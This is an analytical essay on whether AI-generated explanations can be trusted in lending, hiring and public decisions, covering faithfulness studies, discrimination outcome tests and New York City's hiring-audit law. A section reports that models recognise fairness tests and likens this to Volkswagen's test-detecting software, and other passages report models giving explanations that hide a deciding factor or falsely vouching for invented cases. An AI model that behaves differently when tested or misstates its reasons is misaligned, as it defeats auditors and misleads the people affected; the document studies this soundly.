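The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026. Its test starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. One model answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model predicts how the first will answer about a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

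normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, including those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

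The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and these substitutes helped slightly less. For the GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points. So models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit came from things that another capable model could also say about the case, so a regulator should not treat the whole 35.9% as evidence of self-knowledge.

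The score is also an average across subjects. It was 42.8% for predictions of diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. When they changed a person's race, sex or age in the income prediction task, however, the explanations were no more misleading than usual.

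This evidence is compatible with the work on unverbalized bias. Suppose a model's explanations accurately describe how it weighs debt and income but omit religion, which changes 4 decisions in 100. Someone who relied on the explanations would predict about 96% of the decisions correctly, so the explanations would score well. They would still be useless to the four people whose religion changed the decision. Explanations can do well on this test by covering the factors that usually matter, but discrimination law also protects people from factors that rarely affect a decision.

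### True reasons that leave people refused

Even a true reason may not help someone get a different decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied how language models explain refusals made by fixed rule systems, as a housing agency's chatbot might. The true reasons for these refusals are easy to establish because the rules are fixed.

In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States. Its assets were above the limit and it already owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B generated an explanation that gave only the assets as the reason. The explanation was true and cited the correct regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

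Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. When a refusal has several independent grounds, an explanation has to cover all of them. In six of the seven rule systems, when there were two or more grounds, citing only one correct ground almost never gave the applicant a way to succeed. In the seventh, every ground involved the same fact, so changing that fact removed them all.

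Twenty models explained these refusals. On cases that mostly had several grounds for refusal, five commercial models gave valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. The test is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would overturn the refusal, even a change the explanation does not suggest. When three of the small models were asked to specify exactly what the person should change, following their advice exactly overturned the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time.

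Language models acting as judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations high marks for correctness, largely regardless of whether the explanations would help. A strong judge was much better at identifying the helpful ones when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the models that wrote the explanations to list every rule that caused the refusal also helped, and raised one small model's success rate by 61 percentage points.

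That remedy depends on the model knowing the rules. Without the policy text, the share of Gemma-4-31B's explanations that were valid fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing from 100% to 15%. A lender that asks a chatbot to explain an opaque credit model's refusal puts the chatbot in a similar position. An invalid explanation might still comply with Regulation B, which requires the principal reasons for a refusal but not advice that works.

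### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

Models might also explain the same decision better to some people than to others. Veldanda compared explanations for pairs of people who differed only in their apparent race, sex, age or religion, and reported significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. But the main analysis ignored the direction of each difference. Two explanations of the same decision nearly always differ by a few words, so this method would produce a disparity even if the model treated every group alike. Veldanda did not compare pairs from the same group to measure normal variation.

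The results that show the direction of each difference are more informative but much weaker. Women received explanations that were 17 words longer on average than men's, with more distinct reasons. Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians, in text that was slightly harder to read. Only these four of 25 results were significant, and one or two would be likely by chance. The religious comparison used only eight scenarios, and no differences by race were significant. Nobody checked whether readers found the shorter explanations less useful. Whether explanations differ between groups still matters for credit, because Agarwal and colleagues found that one model gave more reasons for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods. But Veldanda's study does not establish a general pattern.

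### What a regulator may infer from lawful reasons

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that religion affected a loan refusal, and the lender produces a rationale that cites only debt and income. The rationale's value as evidence depends on how often religion appears in the model's rationales when it has affected the decision. If that rate is 12.4%, as in the flipped loan decisions, the chance falls from 10% to about 8.9%.

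The true disclosure rate may be higher, because many of those flips were probably random. If only the 93 or so extra flips were due to religion, and every citation of religion came from one of them, the rate would be about 47%. The chance would then fall to about 5.6%, still more than half its original value. Arcuschin and colleagues selected this factor because the model rarely cited it. Silence would be stronger evidence for a factor such as location, which models cite almost every time it matters.

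A rationale that does cite an unlawful factor is much more informative, and gives the regulator good reason to investigate even if the model calls the factor irrelevant. The lawful factors a rationale cites are also useful, because explanations on average help predict what a model will do. A regulator can reasonably treat "debt too high" as a hypothesis about how the model decides, but should not assume it covers everything that influenced the decision.

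To rely on the model's silence about religion, the regulator would need to know how often the model mentions religion when religion affects its decisions on this task. The only way to measure that is to change the applicants' religion and rerun the model, and that test would already show whether religion affects its decisions.

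## What reasons are for and which purposes need them to be true

Suppose the mortgage lender's letter gives the applicant's debt as the reason for refusal, but the model rejected her because of her neighbourhood. How much this matters depends on what the reason is for. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists five purposes, some of which mainly serve the organisation that uses the system, such as winning acceptance for it and improving the model. Laws that require reasons have other purposes, and a plausible reason still serves some of them even if it wasn't the real basis for the decision.

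### What a false reason can still do

If a lender's letter gives debt as the reason for its decision, the applicant will check her debts for mistakes. But if the real reason was her neighbourhood, which the lender got wrong because it had recorded the wrong address, the letter would give her no reason to check the address, and she would find the error only by luck.

A false reason is worse than no advice, because an applicant who is told that her debts were the problem might spend two years paying them off, apply again and get the same answer. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, compare this to two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The pilot in front could have several good reasons to slow down, but the pilot behind needs to know the real one to predict when it will happen again. If the leader slows because of thick cloud but blames the distance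 between the planes, they may collide the next time they meet cloud.

A mortgage applicant can use a false reason to challenge a refusal only if the lender has to keep to that reason. Federal agencies have to defend their decisions in court on the reasons they originally gave, but mortgage lenders do not. If the applicant proves that her debt is lower than the lender claimed, the lender can reconsider her application, refuse it again and give another reason.

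Some legal rules limit what a lender may do, and others limit its reasons for doing it. If a lender never lends to people whose debt payments exceed 36% of their income, and an applicant's are 40%, it may refuse her under that policy whatever its model relied on. But a rule against refusing people because of their race limits the lender's reasons, so citing a lawful reason that played no part in the decision does not show that the lender obeyed the rule.

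The duty to give reasons can also discipline the decision-maker. Gillis and Simons argue that institutions decide more carefully and consistently when they know they must justify themselves to someone who can punish them. A loan officer who has to write down why she refused a loan may realise while writing that she has no good reason. If software writes the reason for her, she can refuse the loan without examining her reasons.

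Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan of this kind in Nevada. The state's employment department wanted a Google AI service to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. Pasquale worries that referees will rubber-stamp plausible drafts to look more productive. Five minutes is hardly enough to check a ruling against a transcript. Experts also warned that a court might be unable to overturn a referee's mistaken findings.

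People may also want reasons because they want respect. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. A convincing but false letter could make the applicant more willing to accept the decision for as long as she believed it, but the lender would be misleading her, which is disrespectful. Babic and Cohen call such an explanation "a kind of moral sedative".

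### Causes and justifications

When a lender tells an applicant "Your debt is too high for your income," the lender can mean that her debt led the model to refuse her, or that her debt is a good reason to refuse her. The first is a report of causes and the second is a justification. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish asking why a system denied someone credit from asking why that person is not creditworthy. A false report of causes is worthless, but a justification can be sound even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided.

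Hadfield argues in *Explanation and justification* that people affected by a decision mostly want a justification. If researchers scanned the brain of a loan officer who refused a loan, they might truthfully report that a certain region was instrumental in the refusal, but that would be neither a good nor a bad reason for it. A valid justification would be that the lender did not expect the loan to be profitable.

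Babic and Cohen take Hadfield to mean that a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, whether or not it was the real one. But in her essay, Hadfield also wants people to know that the decision was not random and did not depend on illegitimate factors, which are claims about what caused it. So the applicant may not need to know how the model weighed her debt against her savings, but she does need to know that her race played no part, and she cannot learn that from a list of lawful reasons.

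#### Testing a justification

The lender's justification can fail on its merits or because the lender applies it inconsistently. To test the merits, an investigator could check whether past borrowers with debt ratios of 40% defaulted more often than others. To test consistency, the investigator would look at other applicants with the same ratio. Suppose the lender approved 30 of 50 such applicants from group A but only 5 of 50 from group B, and the two groups' finances were otherwise similar. Then a debt ratio of 40% cannot be the whole reason for the refusals, and the investigator can show this without knowing how the model works.

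Babic and Cohen give a similar example of a judge who explains harsh sentences by saying that the defendant showed no remorse. Each explanation might be acceptable on its own, but someone would have to compare cases to see that the judge gives it only when the defendant is Black.

A determined lender can often evade the consistency test. No two applicants match in every respect, so the lender can always point to another difference, such as less time in the same job. The test is much stronger if the lender committed to a rule before seeing the applications.

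Inconsistent reasons may both be accurate, because a complex model can treat the same debt differently in two applications. Babic and Cohen call methods such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design", partly because they can explain two refusals with rules that contradict each other. They compare these methods to a clerk who has to explain why a judge denied someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that the lack of one was the reason. But LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, whereas the clerk cannot test how the judge would have decided on different facts. The comparison better fits a chatbot that receives a credit model's decision from a lender and has to supply the reasons.

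#### Which one the law asks for

Credit notices and explanations under the GDPR must give causes, because they must describe what the company actually did. A claim of intentional discrimination also depends on causes. Business necessity depends on justification, so an employer can defend a model it does not understand. Negligence likewise depends on whether the company's precautions were reasonable, whatever its managers were thinking. Federal agencies need a reason that is both adequate and genuine.

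According to Babic and Cohen, an appeal court takes a trial judge's stated reasons at face value and considers whether they are legitimate, although the judge may have had other motives. They discuss the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, who argues that the law rarely requires judges to disclose the real reasons for their decisions.

Australian law sometimes requires officials to consider material themselves. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to understand what the representations said and form his own view. Pasquale thinks courts should use such doctrines against officials who simply sign what a language model has written. Under this rule, even an excellent justification would not make the decision lawful, because the official would not have considered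 the material as the law required.

### What a true explanation leaves open

Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a decision was justified. The philosopher Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people make that judgement. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to get from an explanation to a judgement. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow but cannot see the sense of. An explanation helps with inscrutability but may not help people see why the rules make sense.

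Intuition works well when a rule is obviously wrong. In one case, researchers found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, but it existed because patients with asthma had gone to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that the rule was dangerous. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer, even an expert might not have known whether the rule made sense.

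People are also good at inventing stories to fit a rule. Selbst and Barocas discuss a well-known model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background of the photographs. The usual story is that wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing if the animals had been swapped.

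They argue that judging a nonintuitive rule requires knowing why the developers built the model as they did. They imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses Black applicants more often. If a lawyer asks the lead engineer why such data should predict repayment, she can only answer that it does. But the company's records might show that her team tested the model with and without the data and found that including it narrowed the racial gap. No explanation of the finished model would have revealed this. The records could also show whether the lender wanted to minimise defaults or maximise profit, and which alternatives it rejected.

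If the mortgage lender wrote a new letter admitting that the model had relied on her neighbourhood, the applicant would know the cause. She would still need records like these to judge whether the lender had a good reason to let the model use that information. Such records can mislead too, like any company's account of its own conduct, but a court can question the people who wrote them.

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the kind of explanation people want is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and she recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. That could work well for judging the lender, but the applicant would still not know what to change unless someone also reran her application with different figures.

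### Whether human reasons are any better

People give false reasons too, often without knowing it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by guessing at plausible causes, much as an observer would.

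Later researchers thought this conclusion was too sweeping. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are thinking during a task, even if they are poor at explaining afterwards why they did something. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs, then secretly swapped the one they had chosen. Without help, people usually miss such a swap and then give reasons for a choice they never made. When an expert interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen, they noticed the swap about 80% of the time. The reasons people give are therefore unreliable, but good questioning can improve them.

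John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Courts accept the ordinary reasons that judges give for their verdicts, even though those reasons may be rationalisations, and nobody demands a neurological account of how a judge decided. Zerilli and his colleagues thought machines should have to meet the same standard.

#### How courts test human reasons

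Courts, however, let workers challenge an employer's reasons. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a worker who alleges intentional discrimination first presents basic evidence that suggests it. The employer then has to state a lawful reason for its decision. The worker can try to prove that this reason is a pretext, for example by showing that the employer changed its story, broke its own policy, or treated similar workers of another race better. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from the worker's initial evidence combined with proof that the stated reason was false, because people often lie to hide their guilt.

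A false reason is much weaker evidence that an employer is hiding something when the reason came from a model. Many federal courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if it was mistaken. A manager might read in the model's explanation that a candidate lacked project management experience, believe it and repeat it in court. The reason could be false without anyone having lied, so disproving it would not show that the manager had anything to hide.

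#### Three replies to the charge of a double standard

Lawyers can question a person under oath, and a court can punish the person for lying. If they question a language model, its answers are only more text, and it faces no penalty if they are false. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

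Inventing reasons also takes a person some effort. The Citibank employees who wanted excuses for refusing Armenian Americans had to ask one another for them, which left evidence. A language model can justify either decision on the same facts in seconds, so a detailed, well-written rationale no longer suggests that someone thought about the case.

In another reply, Babic and Cohen accept that people often cannot know their real motives and that demanding the impossible from judges would be unfair. But they think the law can demand real reasons from algorithms, because developers can build interpretable models. This argument does not make an opaque model's explanations any more reliable.

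Zerilli and his colleagues are right that demanding a complete account of a model's workings asks more of it than anyone asks of a person. But holding both to the same standard would still require grounds for believing a reason besides its plausibility. Questioning and the threat of punishment can provide those grounds for a person, while a model needs either a test or a person responsible for checking it.

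### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Organisations often rely on a person to check a model's decisions, who may be reading the model's own reasons. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such reasons help people notice wrong answers. They showed each participant, a high school graduate, eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

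Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
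| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chain of thought made people more likely to accept right answers but no more likely to accept wrong ones. Its readers judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as readers of the two-sided arguments, while people who saw only the answers judged 53.8% correctly. With about 200 judgements in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five.

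A reviewer's feeling of having understood a model is poor evidence that the model was right. Participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and they gave the highest marks to the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had not produced the answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

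A loan officer is in a similar position to the participants when the model's judgement is hard to verify, although the officer can check some of the facts and a loan refusal, unlike an exam question, may have no correct answer. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against its answer. A lender could do the same by showing its staff the best case for approving an applicant alongside the model's reasons for refusing her. Neither argument would have to describe how the model decided, because the officer would use them to make a fresh judgement about the loan.

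## Where outcome tests go wrong

An investigator can count refusals without trusting anything a model writes about itself, but the counts can suggest discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Part of the mortgage lender's gap may reflect real differences in applicants' finances, so investigators usually adjust for income, debt and credit scores. Gaebler and Goel (2024) explain in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the adjusted result misleads if investigators leave out something relevant that the lender knew. If group B's applicants had smaller savings and the investigator had no data on savings, the lender could look biased even if it had treated everyone alike.

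Adjusting for too much is just as bad, because it can hide how the lender discriminates. Suppose the lender refuses everyone in one district and approves everyone in another, and most of group B live in the first. Within each district both groups have the same approval rate, so an investigator who adjusts for district will find no gap. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes this point about redlining, the refusal to lend in minority neighbourhoods.

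Statistics alone can't show which adjustments are fair, because that depends on which factors the lender can justify using. An investigator should therefore report the gap between groups both with and without the adjustments.

### Becker's test

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed that investigators look at what happens to people after they are approved. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard, applicants from group B must be safer to get loans, so those who do should default less often than group A's borrowers. The investigator doesn't need to know everything the lender knew about each applicant. Economists call this the outcome test, where "outcome" means whether borrowers repay, not how many applicants the lender approves.

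Becker's test compares average default rates, but a lender's standard matters most for people close to the limit. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Half of group A's borrowers have a 2% risk and half have a 9% risk, while all of group B's borrowers have a 9% risk. The average default rate is 5.5% for group A and 9% for group B. Under Becker's test, the lender would appear to have been lenient towards group B, even though it applied the same rule to everyone. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

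The same flaw can hide discrimination. Suppose instead that half of group B's applicants have a risk of 6% and half have a risk of 9%, and that the lender approves only those whose risk is below 7%. It refuses people from group B while lending to people from group A with the same risk. Yet group B's borrowers default 6% of the time, slightly more than group A's 5.5%, so under the test the lender appears, if anything, to have favoured group B.

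Becker's test also leaves out everyone the lender refused. In the earlier example where the mortgage lender's model made 150 mistakes, it refused 24% of the people in group B who would have repaid, but only 5% of those in group A. Among the people it approved, 9.5% of group B and 6.7% of group A defaulted. The test would therefore not show that the model was harming group B.

### Repairing the test

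The most direct fix is to compare people who only just qualified. When the lender approves everyone with a risk below 10%, those people have a risk of 9% in both groups, which correctly suggests a single rule. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) made this comparison with American credit data. Borrowers who had only just qualified defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group, so averages can be a poor guide to the lender's standard. The study found no significant difference in these borrowers' risk between groups, and so no evidence of a double standard. An investigator can find such borrowers more easily when a model makes the decisions, because their scores are just above the cut-off. But the lender must disclose the scores and have made enough loans near the cut-off.

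In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to try to estimate each group's risks and the standard applied to that group at the same time. They found that infra-marginality can make Becker's test misleading in practice. Gaebler and Goel later noted that the method's results depend on assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm.

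Gaebler and Goel suggest inferring discrimination against a group only when a lender approves the group's applicants less often and those it approves repay more often. Suppose the lender is no stricter with group B than with group A. If group B's applicants are safer overall, the lender should approve at least as large a share of them. If they are riskier overall, the ones it approves should repay no more often than group A's borrowers. So if group B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the lender must be holding it to a higher standard. Gaebler and Goel applied this reasoning to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

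The argument assumes that group B's share of applicants rises steadily, or falls steadily, as risk increases. This was roughly true in the data on lending, law students, bail and policing that Gaebler and Goel examined. The assumption can fail when a lender can predict one group's repayment much more precisely than the other's. In their counterexample, a lender approves everyone who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. The approval rates and repayment rates both suggest discrimination against the second group, although the lender used the same rule for everyone.

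The combined test can also miss real harm. The mortgage lender approves group B less often, but group B's borrowers also repay less often, so the test is inconclusive. And a test for double standards does not cover everything that disparate impact law prohibits. A lender could ignore applicants' individual records, judge them by their neighbourhood's average, and apply a single cut-off. It would pass the test even if it refused many people in group B who would have repaid.

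### Testing the inputs

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose an "input accountability test" for this kind of unfairness. They base it on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards in Alabama. The requirements excluded about 41% of American women and fewer than 1% of men. The state argued that guards had to be strong. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate aim, but the state had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required.

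An investigator using the test starts by asking whether the model's target, the thing it predicts, is legitimate. In lending, Bartlett and colleagues argue, courts accept creditworthiness but would not accept a borrower's reluctance to shop around, which might make the loan more profitable. The investigator then divides each input into a part that the target explains and a remainder, e:

height = a + b × strength + e

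Finally, the investigator checks whether the remainder is related to protected group membership. Women are typically shorter than equally strong men, so the remainder is related to sex and height fails the test. A direct measure of strength would pass, even if fewer women than men were strong enough for the job. The test therefore allows for real differences between applicants, as long as they are differences in the target. Bartlett and colleagues consider the test legally safer after *Ricci* than adjusting a model until every group has the same results.

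The test depends on how well the target is measured. An algorithm from the insurer UnitedHealth used the cost of people's care to estimate how sick they were. Black patients' care had historically cost less than that of equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. If an investigator also used cost as the target, an input that tracked cost perfectly would leave no remainder and so would pass, however badly it tracked illness. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that statistical significance is hard to interpret in very large datasets.

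Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess argued in 2019 that regulating a model's inputs was impractical. Each time they fitted a model of loan defaults to a new random sample, it selected different inputs. Bartlett and colleagues reply that the lender eventually has to deploy one model, and an investigator can test that model's inputs. This is a good answer for a credit model with 20 inputs, but a language model that reads a whole application has no list of inputs to test.

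### When the audit affects the result

The result of a counterfactual test can depend on how the investigator asks the question. Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that models deciding who should receive charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for the same effect in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with names as the only sign of race and sex. Each request asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four applicants.

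None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage Lukk found. In the rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The data were too noisy to establish which effect was really larger.

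The study could have missed small disparities. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known sizes in the rankings, they reliably recovered the large ones but not ones as small as those in dispute. They also found that, in a check with reworded instructions, they had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which made the models seem to penalise those names. Those applications had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. The penalty almost disappeared when they accounted for this difference.

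#### Models that recognise a test

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models requests they had answered earlier and asked what the requests were for. Some contained four copies of one application under names that suggested different races. For these, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of purposes, and 89% of their answers described such a test without a list. The models had given all four applicants the same rank in every case, which revealed nothing about any preference.

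A model that detects a test may treat people more carefully during the test than in ordinary work. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running, so the cars passed but polluted much more on the road. Similarly, an auditor who gives a language model an obvious fairness test may not learn how it treats people in ordinary work.

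Vohra and Ravikiran did not show that recognising a test changed the models' decisions. The models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The models may have ranked the applicants equally because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed ties.

Auditors can make a test harder to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four applicants different qualifications and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias. When the models chose from the list, they picked fairness or bias 70% of the time. But they picked it 74% of the time for similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably prompted the answer.

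#### Studies that do find disparities

Other studies from 2026 were less reassuring. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. For every model in both roles, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. But the versions differed in more than the name, so a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a man as a "technical" one. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

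The result can also depend on which decision an auditor tests. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less pay. An auditor who tested only hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women.

These studies conflict with Vohra and Ravikiran's less than they seem to. Both used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and both found that women did worse on pay, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not test. Vohra and Ravikiran also used very short prompts and switched off the models' reasoning where they could. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, bare prompts hid most of the gap. The newer models may be fairer, or Vohra and Ravikiran's test may have been too artificial to reveal a problem. An employer would need to test its own prompts with its own job descriptions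 to find out.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the summary gives a selection rate and an impact ratio. If the tool produces scores, the summary gives the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a very poor ratio and still using the tool.

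Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median measure cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

#### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions, and job applicants cannot check.

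*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits, and 53% of them included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some of the others measured very little. Auditors may use "test data" if an employer has too few real results, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on pooled results from several companies that use the same tool, even if the pool includes few or none of their own applicants.

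Pooling results across positions can hide discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening games from the vendor pymetrics. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to attribute to chance. These positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. Before the researchers corrected for testing so many positions, 17.6% of positions met both criteria.

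Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana's explanation of how disparities can cancel out in an overall result. A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for each kind of job. If the model selects 40 from group A and 60 from group B for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs, each group's overall selection rate is 50%. The impact ratio is 1.0 overall but 0.67 for each kind of job.

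#### Applicants missing from the figures

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, the researchers supposed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If there are x of them, that group's selection rate must satisfy

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

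Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and no group does better, so the published ratio is 1.0. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the true rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and the ratio could be as low as 0.5. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have true values below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure falls to 28% under the assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else.

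Outcome tests need data that someone has to collect, and better formulas can't replace it. Bommasani and colleagues had unusually good access to a vendor's records, but race was still missing for about 60% of the applicants in their study.

#### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

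The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained funding and staff, and generally enforces the law more aggressively. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but those audits could still use pooled data and the median measure, because the rules allow both.

#### Human reviewers and numerical targets

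An audit of the tool may leave out the people who act on its scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision process. Employers often say that a recruiter makes the final decision, but recruiters may just follow the tool. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

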